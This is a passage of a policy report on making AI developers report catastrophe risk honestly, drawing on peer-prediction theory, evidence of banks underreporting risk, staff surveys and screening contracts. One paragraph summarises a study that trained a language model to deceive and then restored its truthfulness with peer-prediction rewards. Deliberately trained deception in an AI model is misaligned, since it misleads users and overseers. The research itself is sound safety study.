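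A regulator could still run choice-matching if it first checked that respondents expect the link. The method has to sort people into groups, so the answers would come in bands, such as below 0.1%, 0.1% to 1%, and above 1%. Bands that wide would leave a premium uncertain by a factor of ten.

### Rules that compare forecasts

Radanovic and Faltings developed a divergence-based version of the truth serum. As in Prelec's method, respondents answer the question and forecast other people's answers, but the official penalises those whose forecasts do not fit their answers. Lehmann lists it among the methods that need neither a common prior nor a large panel, and it can handle questions with several possible answers.

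The official still has to decide what counts as a poor fit. One way is to compare each person's forecast with those of people who gave the same answer. In the previous section's example, sincere respondents who answered Low forecast that 42% would say High, and those who answered High forecast 58%. The lone optimist, who honestly thought Low, forecast 66%, which is 24 points from the others who share its opinion and only eight points from those who do not. A strict penalty would punish it for answering honestly, while a lenient one would let liars go unpunished. The approach suits panels whose members forecast most like the people they agree with.

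*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) instead lets respondents draw different conclusions from the same observation, and nobody needs to know how they reach them. But respondents must still start from a common prior, so the method helps a panel that disagrees about how to read a safety test only if its members held the same beliefs before the test.

In proxy scoring, panelists state a probability directly and are scored against a substitute for the truth, usually the average of the panel's forecasts. Reciprocal scoring splits the panel into two groups and pays the members of each according to how close their group's median is to the other group's. Both are easy to explain and produce the kind of number needed to set a premium.

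The weakness of these methods is that they pay people to predict the panel. Predicting the panel is the same as reporting honestly only if respondents think the panel's figure is a better guide to the truth than their own. Suppose a developer believes the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% but expects the panel to average 5%. If the official scores its report against that average, reporting 0.1% costs the developer about $240,000 on a $100 million stake. A developer that believes 20% and expects the same average loses more by reporting its belief, $2.25 million.

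Dividing the panel into groups makes collusion harder, and one member has little influence on a group's median. But an expert who thinks the other group is wrong still has no reason to pull their own group's median away from the answer the other group will give. Huang, who suspects executives of ulterior motives, could predict their median without agreeing with it.

A regulator could use either rule now. It would learn what panel members expect each other to say, which is useful only if they respect each other's judgement.

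### What no payment rule can elicit

Better design cannot remove the need for all such assumptions. Waggoner and Chen (2013) proved in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that if the official cannot check the answers and does not know how respondents' information is connected, no payment rule makes honesty strictly the best strategy in every case. The result also covers respondents without a common prior.

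The proof imagines one expert who knows more than everyone else. The others learn nothing that would help them tell the possibilities apart, so their answers are the same whatever the expert has seen. The expert's pay can depend only on the expert's answer and the others' answers, so the same answer pays best whatever the expert knows. Waggoner and Chen conclude that expert knowledge is the hard part of the problem.

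Zhang and Chen (2014) show in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* that an official can elicit what someone has seen only if it changes their expectations about what others have seen. If two different observations lead to the same expectations, no payment can make the person strictly prefer to report truthfully in both cases, even if the official knows everyone's prior.

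Suppose a developer finds a flaw that only someone with access to the model's internal workings could detect. If the finding does not change what the developer expects outside testers to report, the official cannot reward the developer for disclosure by comparing its report with theirs. The official has to give the testers the same access or check the finding directly.

Zhang and Chen also designed a method for three or more people that works for almost all the information their theorem allows. Each person reports what they saw, and the next person reads this report before forecasting what the rest saw. The person who made the report earns more if it improved the forecast. The official does not need to know the prior, but the respondents must share one. Zhang and Chen left the case without a common prior for later work.

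Witkowski and Parkes's method does not contradict these proofs, because it restricts what respondents can believe and relies on the timing of the questions.

Almost all these schemes have a second weakness. Waggoner and Chen showed that if respondents choose from a fixed list of answers, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody's answer reveals anything. If every developer says "reassuring" regardless of its results, none can gain by answering differently. Waggoner and Chen mention two common remedies, making the honest equilibrium the one that people naturally expect each other to choose and checking a small share of the answers. Including some people known to be honest combines the two.

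Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule still rewards honest estimates when there is only a chance that the official will learn the answer. For example, an official who repeats one in ten of a developer's tests can pay ten times as much on those and leave the average incentive unchanged.

*Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification* (February 2026) studies people who report their own ability and want the highest grade they can get, much like a developer that rates its own safety. It gives rules for how often an authority should check each reported level that balance the effort of checking against bias in the grades. An official could check test results in this way, but not a probability of catastrophe.

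### Large panels and other recent theory

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) weakens the common-prior assumption in another way. In its scheme, an expert forecasts one participant's answer, reads a second participant's answer, and then forecasts the first answer again. The more the second answer improves the forecast, the more the second participant earns.

When everyone shares a common prior, honesty is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays anyone more on average. Qiu and colleagues proved that a large and diverse pool of participants and experts can replace the common prior, because the official averages many experts' forecasts, which makes individual peculiarities matter less.

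The proof requires that everyone's prior come from the same population, and that there be a limit on the ratio between the probabilities any two people give to the same answer. If one person thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a colleague will say "dangerous" and another thinks there is a 20% chance, the ratio is 200. If someone gives it no chance at all, there is no limit and the proof does not apply.

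Developers and independent experts are arguably different populations, since developers select themselves by deciding to build the technology. Trout's majority of independent experts would provide the numbers, but the official could not treat the developers as a random sample of such experts.

Qiu and colleagues tested the scheme on language models. They trained a model to deceive, then retrained it using these scores as the reward, which restored most of its lost truthfulness. The forecasts came from a model with 135 million parameters, while the retrained model had 8 billion. This result is encouraging for an official who knows less than the developers, but the models, unlike the developers, had no fee to avoid.

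*A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) analyses a simple scheme for yes-or-no reports in which the official adjusts the ratio of reward to penalty. In some cases, changing the ratio is enough to make people willing both to take part and to report what they saw, but in others no ratio achieves both.

### How people responded in experiments

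The previous section described *Trick or Treat*, a 2014 experiment by Gao, Mao and colleagues in which players of a repeated game learned to lie. It was the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction, and it ran in real time. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) suggests that the problem arises partly because such games have several equilibria, and the honest one need not pay best.

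That matters for the newer methods because most of them also have dishonest equilibria. More encouragingly, *Swissnoise* (Garcin and Faltings, 2014) describes an online opinion platform on which peer prediction performed about as well as prediction markets, where people trade on future events.

Reciprocal scoring has the best experimental record of the methods here. Lehmann reports that Karger and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,284 people online for ten forecasting tasks and assigned them at random to three groups:

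| How the researchers paid people | Result |
|---|---|
| No reward for accuracy | Least accurate |
| Proper scoring against the real outcome | Most accurate |
| Scoring against a separate team of superforecasters | Significantly better than no reward, and slightly but not significantly worse than scoring against the outcome |

People in the last two groups spent as long on the questions and consulted as many sources as each other.

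The participants were predicting the answers of a team of forecasters with a proven record. They probably thought those answers were close to the truth, so trying to match them was much the same as trying to be right. AI developers would instead be predicting the answers of rivals or critics whose judgement they may not respect. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how various policies had affected COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but nobody could know whether they were correct.

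Proxy scoring has been useful for rare events, the kind the official cares about. Lehmann cites Atanasov and colleagues (2025), who found that forecasts of low-probability events were significantly more accurate with proxy scoring than with no reward, and about as accurate as with scoring against the real outcome.

Peer betting, a simple method in which people bet on what other respondents will answer, has also done well. The researchers explain the payments in full instead of just assuring people that honesty pays. Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) had participants guess which of two boxes held a certain mix of marbles. Participants could draw a marble as a clue, but had to do extra unpaid work first. Those who bet on each other's answers drew more clues than those with no incentive, though fewer than those who bet on the correct box. In a second study, peer betting raised the number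 of people admitting that they had broken safety guidance on infectious disease by 10%.

Admitting to a breach of safety rules is close to what the official wants from a developer, although these participants risked only embarrassment. Peer betting also still assumes a slightly weaker form of the common prior. Baillon and Xu showed in 2021 that bets can reveal private evidence without a common prior, but only for yes-or-no questions and with more complicated rules. In a separate study, a similar betting scheme made no difference to honesty.

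Nobody appears to have tested any of these methods on companies with large sums at stake and strongly different priors. Lehmann concludes that governments should not adopt them yet, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak and most are too complicated for respondents to understand. Complexity is less of a problem for developers, which can hire economists, but the weak evidence is more of a problem because those economists would look for ways to beat the rules.

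The table compares the methods as an AI regulator might use them.

| Method | What the official asks for | What the official learns | What it still assumes | Use for an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private-prior peer prediction | A forecast of another tester's result, before and after a test | Whether the developer's result was alarming | The developer has not seen the result before the first forecast, and its prior is not zero | Practical for new tests with two possible results |
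| The minimum-shift version | One forecast, then "alarming" or "reassuring" | The same | Also a known minimum effect of the test on every respondent's belief | Possible, but firm sceptics may break it |
| Correlated agreement | Answers to many similar questions | How reviewers judge each case | Plenty of similar questions | Grading test transcripts, not estimating catastrophe |
| Choice-matching | An opinion and a checkable forecast | Which band of risk a respondent believes | People with the same opinion make similar forecasts | Possible if the official finds a good warning event |
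| Divergence-based truth serum | An opinion and a forecast of others' opinions | The opinion | Forecasts fit opinions in a predictable way | Risky, because it may penalise honest outliers |
| Proxy scoring | A probability | A probability, pulled towards the panel's average | Respondents trust the panel's average more than their own view | Easy to run, weak if the panel is divided |
| Reciprocal scoring | A probability from each member of two groups | Each group's median, pulled towards the other's | Each group respects the other's judgement | Easy to run, best with proven forecasters as the reference group |

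## Statistical tests for underreported risk

The payment rules in the previous section reward honesty only under conditions that the official may not be able to meet, so the official also needs ways to spot underreporting by developers. Bank regulators have the same problem, because they let large banks use their own risk estimates to calculate how much capital they need. Rules from 1996 allowed this for trading, and Basel II extended it to loans in 2007.

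A bank's capital is the part of its funding that comes from shareholders, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Under Basel II, a bank with an approved model estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. The higher the estimate, the more capital the bank must hold against the loan. Capital is costly, so a bank gains by giving a low estimate. An AI developer would have the same incentive to give a low estimate under a risk-priced premium, which rises with the estimated risk.

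### Comparing banks' estimates for the same borrower

US regulators collect data on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Banks that lend to the same company are estimating the same probability of default, so their estimates should be similar. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the estimates of fifteen very large banks for 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. For each loan, they measured how far each bank's estimate was from the median.

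Some banks' estimates were consistently low and others' consistently high, with one bank averaging 25% below the median and another 69% above it. Honest modeling could produce differences this large, so Plosser and Santos checked whether the low estimates came from the banks with the most to gain, and found that they did. A bank with a capital ratio one percentage point lower reported default probabilities about 0.07 points lower for the same borrowers. Across whole loan portfolios, the gap between banks with little capital and banks with plenty was as large as one percentage point.

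An honest explanation is that some banks are relaxed about risk, and for that reason both hold less capital and give lower estimates. Plosser and Santos found several things that this does not easily explain:

- When a bank's capital ratio fell, its own estimates fell relative to those of other banks. A permanent attitude to risk would not produce this change.
- The link with capital was stronger for loans that were large relative to the rest of the bank's lending, where a low estimate saves the most.
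- It was also stronger for borrowers without publicly traded shares. Less public information exists about these companies, so the banks had more discretion.
- The estimates of banks with little capital were a poorer guide to the interest rates those banks charged. An honest optimist would use the same optimistic estimate to set the rate, so the mismatch suggests that the banks left information out of their reports.

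They also considered incompetence, but a bank with a poor model should make errors in both directions.

This method compares each bank only with the others, so if every bank halved its estimates, none would stand out for doing so.

### Comparing reported risk with defaults and interest rates

In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) compared banks' estimates of default probability with what later happened, using German loan data from 2008 to 2012 on 45 banks that had adopted their own models. Supervisors approved these models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others. The bank estimated default probabilities for both groups.

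When banks' estimates of default risk did not affect their capital requirements, the estimates were close to the actual default rate or slightly above it. When the estimates did affect capital requirements, they averaged 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of those loans defaulted each year. Even for the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower if they affected the capital requirement.

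Behn and colleagues then sorted the loans in the second group by the risk that the banks had reported.

| Reported chance of default | Actual default rate as a multiple of the reported one | Capital required per €100 of unsecured lending | Capital required if actual default rates were used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | About 9 | €1.90 | €6.10 |
| 0.1% to 0.4% | 4.5 | €3.90 | €7.80 |
| 0.4% to 1.1% | 2.7 | €6.70 | €9.40 |
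| Above 1.1% | 1.2 | €13.50 | €14.30 |

The banks' reports were least accurate for the loans that looked safest. Under the Basel formula, required capital rises fastest at low default probabilities, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital on these same loans. Had the banks used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%.

Plosser and Santos, by contrast, found that the link between low capital and low estimates was stronger for riskier borrowers. The difference may arise because they measured gaps in percentage points, while the table uses ratios. A bank that halved every estimate would be 0.05 points too low on a loan with a 0.1% chance of default and two points too low on a loan with a 4% chance. Ratios suit the AI case better because a fee that matches the expected loss is proportional to the probability.

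The interest rates are the best evidence that the banks knew they were underreporting risk. The banks charged an average of 8.8% on the loans whose risk estimates affected capital requirements and 7.9% on the others, although they had reported the first group as safer. A bank loses money if it charges a risky borrower too little, so it has reason to base the rate on its real estimate of the risk. Behn and colleagues had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small part of their sample.

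Behn and colleagues also considered innocent explanations, including the winner's curse. A borrower tends to go to the bank whose model gives it the lowest risk estimate, so the estimates on a bank's books will be too low even if every bank is honest. The researchers couldn't rule this out, but it does not explain why the banks charged these borrowers more.

The mismatch between reported risk and actual losses was worse where banks could estimate more of the inputs themselves. This counts against another explanation for the mismatch, that supervisors made banks stick to approved models that had gone out of date. If that were the cause, banks with more freedom should have done better.

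The timing also suggests that incentives played a role. For loans made in the year after the new rules began, banks underestimated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009, and about one point more in 2010, than for loans made the year before. The researchers found no such difference among loans whose capital requirement did not depend on the estimate. Banks also did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new rules. Supervisors would probably have noticed such cuts.

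Behn and colleagues suggest that banks became less likely to include unfavourable judgements, such as doubts about a company's managers, in their estimates. They do not accuse the banks of fraud. A firm can underreport its risk in this way without anyone writing down a number they know to be false.

### Counting breaches of a reported limit

Banks report a daily loss threshold for their trading, called value-at-risk. At the usual setting, a bank expects to lose more than this on one trading day in 100, or about 0.63 times a quarter. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher threshold, so cautious and bold banks should expect the same number of breaches.

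Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected limits and breaches for 16 large commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to what accurate limits would produce. But the average was 0.09 in the calm years up to 2006, 1.52 during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

Banks that reported their risk honestly could still have had breaches in the crisis, because markets moved more than anyone expected. To allow for this, Begley and colleagues compared banks with one another within the same quarter, and each bank with its own average. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Honest errors should not cluster after a bank loses capital.

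A bank that was unprepared for the crisis might have lost capital and had a failing model at the same time, without deliberately underreporting its risk. Begley and colleagues tested this explanation using regulators' penalties for breaches. A bank with up to four breaches in a year faces no penalty, but from the fifth it faces closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with four breaches therefore has a strong reason to avoid another, while a bank with five has already incurred much of the penalty.

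Banks just above the line between four and five breaches had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. This suggests that banks above the line underreport risk, because incentives change abruptly there while the quality of a bank's model probably doesn't. The inference depends on that assumption, and a bank with five breaches may have a slightly worse model than a bank with four.

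Begley and colleagues also found a way banks may have underreported risk. Limits should rise after markets become more volatile, but they rose less at banks with little capital, which may have chosen to assume calmer markets.

### How regulators responded

The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) acknowledged that banks have an incentive to minimise their risk estimates when those estimates set their capital. It made three main changes:

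- A floor limits the benefit of using a model. A bank's total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard method gives.
- Banks that keep their models must use at least a minimum probability of default.
- Banks can no longer use their own models for shareholdings or for operational risk, which includes fraud and system failures. They can estimate fewer inputs for loans to large companies and to other banks.

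Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted assets under the standard method and €50 billion under its own model. The floor raises the second figure to €72.5 billion. *Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%* gives the Committee's estimate of the reforms' overall effect on 84 large international banks, based on figures from the end of 2024.

Supervisors also inspected the models more closely. Behn and colleagues describe a review that the European Central Bank began in 2017, with more than 200 on-site examinations. In March 2026, US regulators proposed ending the approaches that rely on the largest banks' internal models, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

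These reforms mostly limit what a bank can gain from a low estimate, whether or not the bank believes it. An official could treat AI developers the same way. With a floor at 72.5% of the panel's estimate, a developer that reported 0.2% when the panel estimated 2% would pay as if the risk were 1.45%. A developer that sincerely believed the 0.2% would pay the same as one that was underreporting, so the official would still want to know which it was.

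### Rating a shared model

Banks in a syndicate all rate the same borrower, but each AI developer would mainly rate its own model. The official can create a common reference by asking all respondents to also rate a publicly downloadable model that none of them built. Each respondent estimates the chance that this model will contribute to a defined catastrophe within a given period.

Suppose a panel of independent experts puts this chance at 1% for the shared model and 2% for the latest model from each of two developers.

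| Respondent | Shared model | Developer's own model | Ratio to the panel, shared model | Ratio to the panel, own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 1% | 2% | 1 | 1 |
| Developer A | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| Developer B | 1% | 0.2% | 1 | 1/10 |

Developer A's risk estimates for its own model and the shared model are both a fifth of the panel's, and A and the panel both rate A's model as twice as dangerous as the shared one. We would expect this if A were equally sceptical about both models, so its low estimate for its own model does not suggest that it is favouring that model.

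Developer B agrees with the panel about the shared model's risk, so general scepticism about AI risk cannot explain its 0.2% estimate for its own model. The panel thinks B's model is twice as dangerous as the shared one, while B thinks it is a fifth as dangerous.

B may still be honest, because it has evidence about its own model that the panel has not seen. To move from 2% to 0.2%, B would need test results about ten times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. Two independent results, each a little over three times as likely if the model is safe, would be enough. The official can ask B to show its results to reviewers. If the reviewers also end up near 0.2%, B's private evidence explains the gap. If they move only from 2% to 1.5%, most of the gap is still unexplained.

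Such a review would not rule out other innocent explanations. B's founders may be overconfident about their own work. B may have trained several versions and released the one with the best safety results, which would be partly due to luck, much as the winner's curse affects a bank's loans. Or B may think that controlling who can use a model reduces the risk far more than the panel believes, so it would honestly give a low figure for a model it keeps on its own servers and a high one for a model that anyone can download. The official could check this last explanation by adding a second shared model with similar controls.

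A developer that anticipates the test can evade it by underreporting the risk of both models. If B believes the risks are 1% and 2%, it can report 0.1% and 0.2%. Both are a tenth of the panel's figures, so B looks like a more extreme version of A. Lying about the shared model costs B nothing, because nobody pays a fee on it.

The official can weaken the incentive for this lie by having developers rate each other's models too. Suppose, as in the first section's illustration, that each fee is based on the average of 100 respondents' estimates and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. B saves $180 million by reporting 0.2% instead of 2% for its own model. To look consistent, it must also report a tenth of its true estimate for its rivals' models, which saves each rival a similar amount if B thinks their models are equally risky. B would still pay less, but it would gain no advantage over its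 competitors.

However, developers would then be tempted to exaggerate the danger of rivals' models. If an honestly optimistic developer did this, it would look like a firm that was optimistic only about its own product. The official therefore also needs the neutral shared model.

The timing of the German reform suggests another check. The official could collect estimates for a year or two before any fee depends on them, then see whether the estimates fall once the fee begins. A developer that expected the fee would lower its estimates early, but its older internal estimates and public statements would be harder to change. Contracts that make a developer lose money if its stated estimate is wrong would test its beliefs more directly.

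### Checking estimates against conduct

AI developers do not charge an interest rate that reflects the chance of catastrophe, so the official has to look for other decisions that depend on it, such as how much a developer spends on safety. Suppose a developer reports a 0.1% chance that its model will cause a catastrophe, would itself lose $500 billion if that happened, and spends $2 billion on safeguards that halve the risk. At 0.1%, the safeguards are worth only $250 million to the developer. They would pay for themselves only if the developer believed the chance was at least 0.8%.

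A developer can have honest reasons to spend more on safety than its reported risk would justify. Safeguards also prevent smaller accidents, and research that makes a model obey instructions makes it more useful to customers. The company may also care about harm to other people that it would never have to pay for. Low spending is weak evidence that a developer thinks the risk is low, because a developer that cannot pay for the damage may spend too little even if it thinks the risk is high.

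Developers would cut safety spending if high spending raised their premiums, so it is safer for the official to use spending to decide which questions to ask than to calculate the premium.

Comparing how a developer treats its own models avoids some of these difficulties. If it reports a 0.2% risk of catastrophe for each of two models but lets only a few staff use the second and keeps it off the internet, the official can ask what the restrictions are for. Plosser and Santos did something similar when they checked how well banks' risk estimates explained the interest rates those banks charged.

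A developer's reported risk can also be compared with its internal thresholds, which are the test results or levels of risk at which its own rules require stricter safeguards. A developer might report a risk of 0.2% even though its safety team has applied rules reserved for models above 1%. The team may have acted out of caution because it was unsure, but the developer should be able to produce the document in which the team said so. Such documents can also matter in court.

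German supervisors let a bank use a model for its capital requirement only if the bank had already used the model internally for at least three years. An official could likewise ask a developer for the estimate that its board used when it approved the training run. The German rule did not prevent underreporting, partly because banks could still choose what information to put into the model.

### Asking the staff

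Some employees have seen the same test results as their executives, so if B's leaders report 0.2% and cite private evidence, the official can ask the people who ran the tests. Anonymous answers would make it harder for the company to punish anyone who disagreed.

The staff should also rate both models. Suppose the median employee with access to the tests gives 1% for the shared model and 2% for B's own. The staff then agree with the panel on both models, and B's leaders differ from them only on their own company's model. Private evidence is not a convincing explanation for that difference unless the leaders know something that their testers do not. If the staff gave 5% and 10%, they would be more worried than the panel about AI in general, which is a difference in worldview.

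Staff surveys have their own biases. People who work on safety may have chosen the job because they were already worried, while employees who own shares would gain from a lower fee. In a team of ten, a manager may be able to guess who gave which answers. The official would need to run the survey independently and choose respondents from a full list of those with access.

A news report gives some idea of how far staff opinion can differ from a decision to release a model. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November 2026), Mills reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen sources, who say the gap between AI's power and human control is widening dangerously fast.

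This isn't evidence that either company has underreported its risk. Neither has submitted an estimate to an official, and a company that holds back a model because its staff are worried is acting consistently with their opinion. The sources chose to speak to a journalist, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. Doubting that a model is safe to release is also not the same as giving a probability of catastrophe.

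The report shows that people inside the companies hold the relevant beliefs and will share them if they can remain anonymous. If one of these companies later released such a model and reported a very low risk, the official would have good reason to survey the staff who had doubted it.

### Few developers and no catastrophes

The bank studies had enough data to separate honest errors from biased ones. Behn and colleagues had 237,985 observations of loans whose capital requirement depended on the banks' estimates. An official overseeing six developers that each release four models a year would have 24 estimates a year.

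With so few developers, an honest one can easily look suspicious. Suppose that honest developers' estimates for their own models typically differ from the panel's by a factor of three in either direction, even after the official allows for their general outlook. If these differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an honest developer has about a 1.8% chance of giving an estimate that is a tenth of the panel's or lower. With six honest developers, the chance that at least one does so is about 10%. If the official repeated the exercise every year for ten years, the chance of this happening at least once would be about two in three.

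Asking each developer about more models would add less evidence than the number of extra estimates suggests, because a company that is overconfident about one of its models is probably overconfident about the next. Six companies are also too few to show a link between developers' finances and their risk estimates like the one between capital and default probabilities. Even with no such link, the developer most short of cash would give the lowest estimate one time in six.

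Plosser and Santos also warn that once banks know a regulator compares them, they may report what they expect the others to report. A developer could likewise avoid attention by reporting an estimate near the expected median, and the test would then push honest optimists and honest pessimists towards the same number.

Behn and colleagues could also check the estimates against actual defaults. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe of the kind the premium covers, and its absence is weak evidence about who is right. If each of the 24 models had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year, the chance that none did would be 62%, compared with 95% if each had a 0.2% chance. A year without a catastrophe is therefore only about 1.5 times as likely under the lower estimate. The Basel Committee concluded that banks cannot reliably model loans that rarely default, and there is even less data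 on AI catastrophes.

The official could count smaller incidents. As with value-at-risk, a developer could state the number of serious security incidents that it expects to exceed in only one quarter out of 20. If that forecast were accurate, and incidents in one quarter did not make incidents in the next more likely, the developer would exceed the limit in four or more of the next eight quarters less than once in 2,000 times. If it did exceed the limit that often, the official would learn that the developer underestimates incidents, by mistake or on purpose. The test would not detect a developer that forecasts incidents honestly but lies about the risk of catastrophe.

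### What outside auditors could add

On 3 December 2026, the White House AI task force and the leaders of AI companies agreed on deadlines for four goals of an existing accord, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). One goal is for companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. The companies also have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

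Auditors with enough access could do several things that an official outside the company cannot:

- They could compile the full list of safety tests that reviewers need.
- They could read the evidence behind an unusually low estimate and give their own probability for both the shared model and the developer's.
- They could compare the number reported to the government with the one used in internal decisions.
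- They could run the anonymous staff survey.

The agreement does not guarantee any of this. Political Wire describes it as nonbinding, and the companies will hire the auditors themselves, so an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason not to challenge a low estimate. No fee depends on these estimates yet, so the first audits could at least record what each company believed before it had a reason to change its answer.

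German supervisors approved the banks' models and still missed the underreporting, partly because they assessed the models one at a time and didn't see the interest rates. Six auditors who each examined one developer would have the same difficulty. The comparison between A and B would work only if all the auditors asked about the same shared model in the same words and sent the answers, with records of safeguards and internal thresholds, to one official.

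## Contracts and bets that reveal what a developer believes

A developer that understates every risk by the same factor can pass the statistical tests, because reporting a low number costs it nothing. The official can make understatement costly by offering a choice of contracts, one of which looks cheap only to a developer that believes the risk is low. Economists call this screening, and car insurers do it when they offer a lower premium in exchange for a higher deductible, which appeals most to drivers who expect few accidents.

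### How a choice reveals a belief

Suppose each developer must choose one of two contracts for the coming year. Contract A costs $10 million. Contract B costs $2 million, plus another $100 million if a defined warning event occurs within the year. The extra payment depends on a warning event because nobody could collect on a bet about extinction.

A developer that puts the chance of the event at *q* expects to pay 2 + 100*q* under B. This equals the price of A when *q* is 8%.

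| Developer | Belief about the event | Expected cost of A | Expected cost of B | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest optimist | 2% | 10 | 4 | B |
| Undecided developer | 8% | 10 | 10 | Either |
| Firm that privately expects trouble | 20% | 10 | 22 | A |

The third firm may have told the official that its estimate is 2%, but to act consistently with that claim it would have to choose B, at an expected loss of $12 million. Each developer can choose without considering what anyone else believes, so the menu still works when priors differ.

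The choice between A and B shows only whether a developer's estimate is above or below 8%. Adding contracts narrows the range. If Contract C costs $6 million plus $40 million if the event occurs, developers with estimates between 6.7% and 10% will take it. If Contract D costs $1.5 million plus $200 million if the event occurs, developers with estimates below 0.5% will take it. Telling very low estimates apart requires large stakes, since a developer choosing D over B risks paying another $100 million to save $500,000 on the fixed cost.

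A menu with a contract for every belief is equivalent to a proper scoring rule. Under the squared-error rule with a stake of 100, a developer that reports *p* pays 100*p*² upfront and another 100(1 − 2*p*) if the event occurs. A developer that reports 2% pays 0.04 upfront and another 96 if the event occurs, while one that reports 20% pays 4 upfront and another 60. A short menu is easier to present to a board.

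### What optimists choose in credit and insurance markets

There is evidence that sincere optimists pick different contracts. *Financial Contracting With Optimistic Entrepreneurs* (Landier and Thesmar, 2006) models founders who choose between a short-term loan, which lets the lender take over the firm if the first year goes badly, and a long-term loan, which does not. In the model, half of all projects are bad. Realists know this, while optimists are certain that their own project is good.

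Suppose a firm borrows €100, half of bad projects still do well in the first year, and a firm that does badly is worth €120 if someone then runs it cautiously. Competing lenders would ask for about €93 back on a short-term loan and €100 on a long-term one. An optimist expects the short-term loan to save €7, while a realist also sees a one-in-four chance of losing a firm worth €120. Both loans cost the realist €100 on average, so a realist who dislikes risk takes the long-term one.

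Landier and Thesmar tested the prediction on French firms. The national statistical office had asked people who started or took over a business in 1994 or 1998 whether they expected it to develop, and the researchers compared the answers with later sales in tax records. Entrepreneurs whose expectations exceeded their results used more short-term credit, but the link was small before any adjustment for other factors.

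A disappointing result can come from bad luck as well as from optimism, so Landier and Thesmar also used the errors that the same founders made three years later to identify lasting optimism. This made the estimated effect about ten times as large. A typical increase in optimism raised the share of credit lines in a firm's bank debt by about 20 percentage points. The method assumes that the later errors had no other connection with how the firm first borrowed, which they call "a leap of faith".

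The official could include a version of the lender's right to take control in Contract B, requiring the developer to suspend its model after a warning event until reviewers clear it. A developer that sincerely doesn't expect the event would expect to give up little by agreeing, and less than a developer that privately expects it.

*Insurance and Perceptions* (Spinnewijn, 2012) studies people who differ only in what they believe about a risk. If each person chooses the contract meant for them from an insurer's menu, a more optimistic person never gets more cover than a less optimistic one. The insurer can therefore separate people by belief even if their true risks are equal, but it can't separate people who hold the same belief and differ in ability or risk.

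Spinnewijn distinguishes two kinds of optimism. Some people think an accident is unlikely whatever they do, and others think their precautions work very well. Young drivers tend to overrate their chance of avoiding an accident and underrate the benefit of driving safely. A developer that thinks like these drivers would take B and spend little on safety. A developer that trusts its safety work would also take B, but would work hard to avoid the $100 million payment.

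Suppose a developer thinks the chance of the event is now 20%, but that spending $1 million on safeguards would cut it to 5%. Under B it expects to pay $8 million (2 + 1 + 5), so it takes B. The developer is being honest, but its choice reflects the risk it expects after adding the safeguards. The official should welcome this result, but should not read it as a judgement on the model as it stands.

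### Sincere developers can still be wrong

A bet shows that a developer's belief is sincere, not that it is accurate. Sandroni and Squintani examined this problem in the *American Economic Review* in 2007 by modeling an insurance market with three kinds of customer. Low-risk and high-risk customers know their risk, while overconfident customers are high-risk but believe they are low-risk. No menu of contracts can separate the overconfident customers from the low-risk ones, because both choose the same contracts.

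Insurers therefore charge both groups a price based on their average risk. If four of five such customers have a 2% risk and the fifth has a 20% risk, the average is 5.6%. With enough overconfident customers, the price rises so far that the whole group stops buying insurance, including those who really are safe.

The same thing would happen with the official's menu. A developer whose true risk is 20% but who sincerely believes it is 2% takes B, as a safe developer does. But the official would lose less than an insurer, because the overconfident developer pays for its own mistake, an average of $22 million a year on B instead of the $4 million it expects. The public remains exposed to the catastrophe.

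Sandroni and Squintani also found that compulsory insurance, which can benefit everyone if people judge their own risk correctly, makes low-risk customers worse off if many others are overconfident. This bears less directly on Trout's compulsory programme because their model covers customers' own losses, and they say it does not apply to liability for harm to others, which is the main concern with AI. A different result may be more useful. Voluntary training that shows some overconfident drivers their real risk lowers the price for safe drivers as well. Independent testing of models could have a similar effect on developers.

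Measuring overconfidence requires a better estimate to compare beliefs with. *Risk Misperceptions and Selection in Insurance Markets* (2016) compared 474 people's views of their own cancer risk with figures from a medical risk index. No such index exists for AI, but estimates of warning events can be checked against whether the events happen. If six developers each have a 20% chance of a warning event every year, the chance that none has one in five years is about 1 in 800, assuming the events are independent. If the chance is 2% each, it is about 55%. Five years without a warning event would therefore be strong evidence for the optimists' estimate of warning events, though not necessarily for their estimate of catastrophe.

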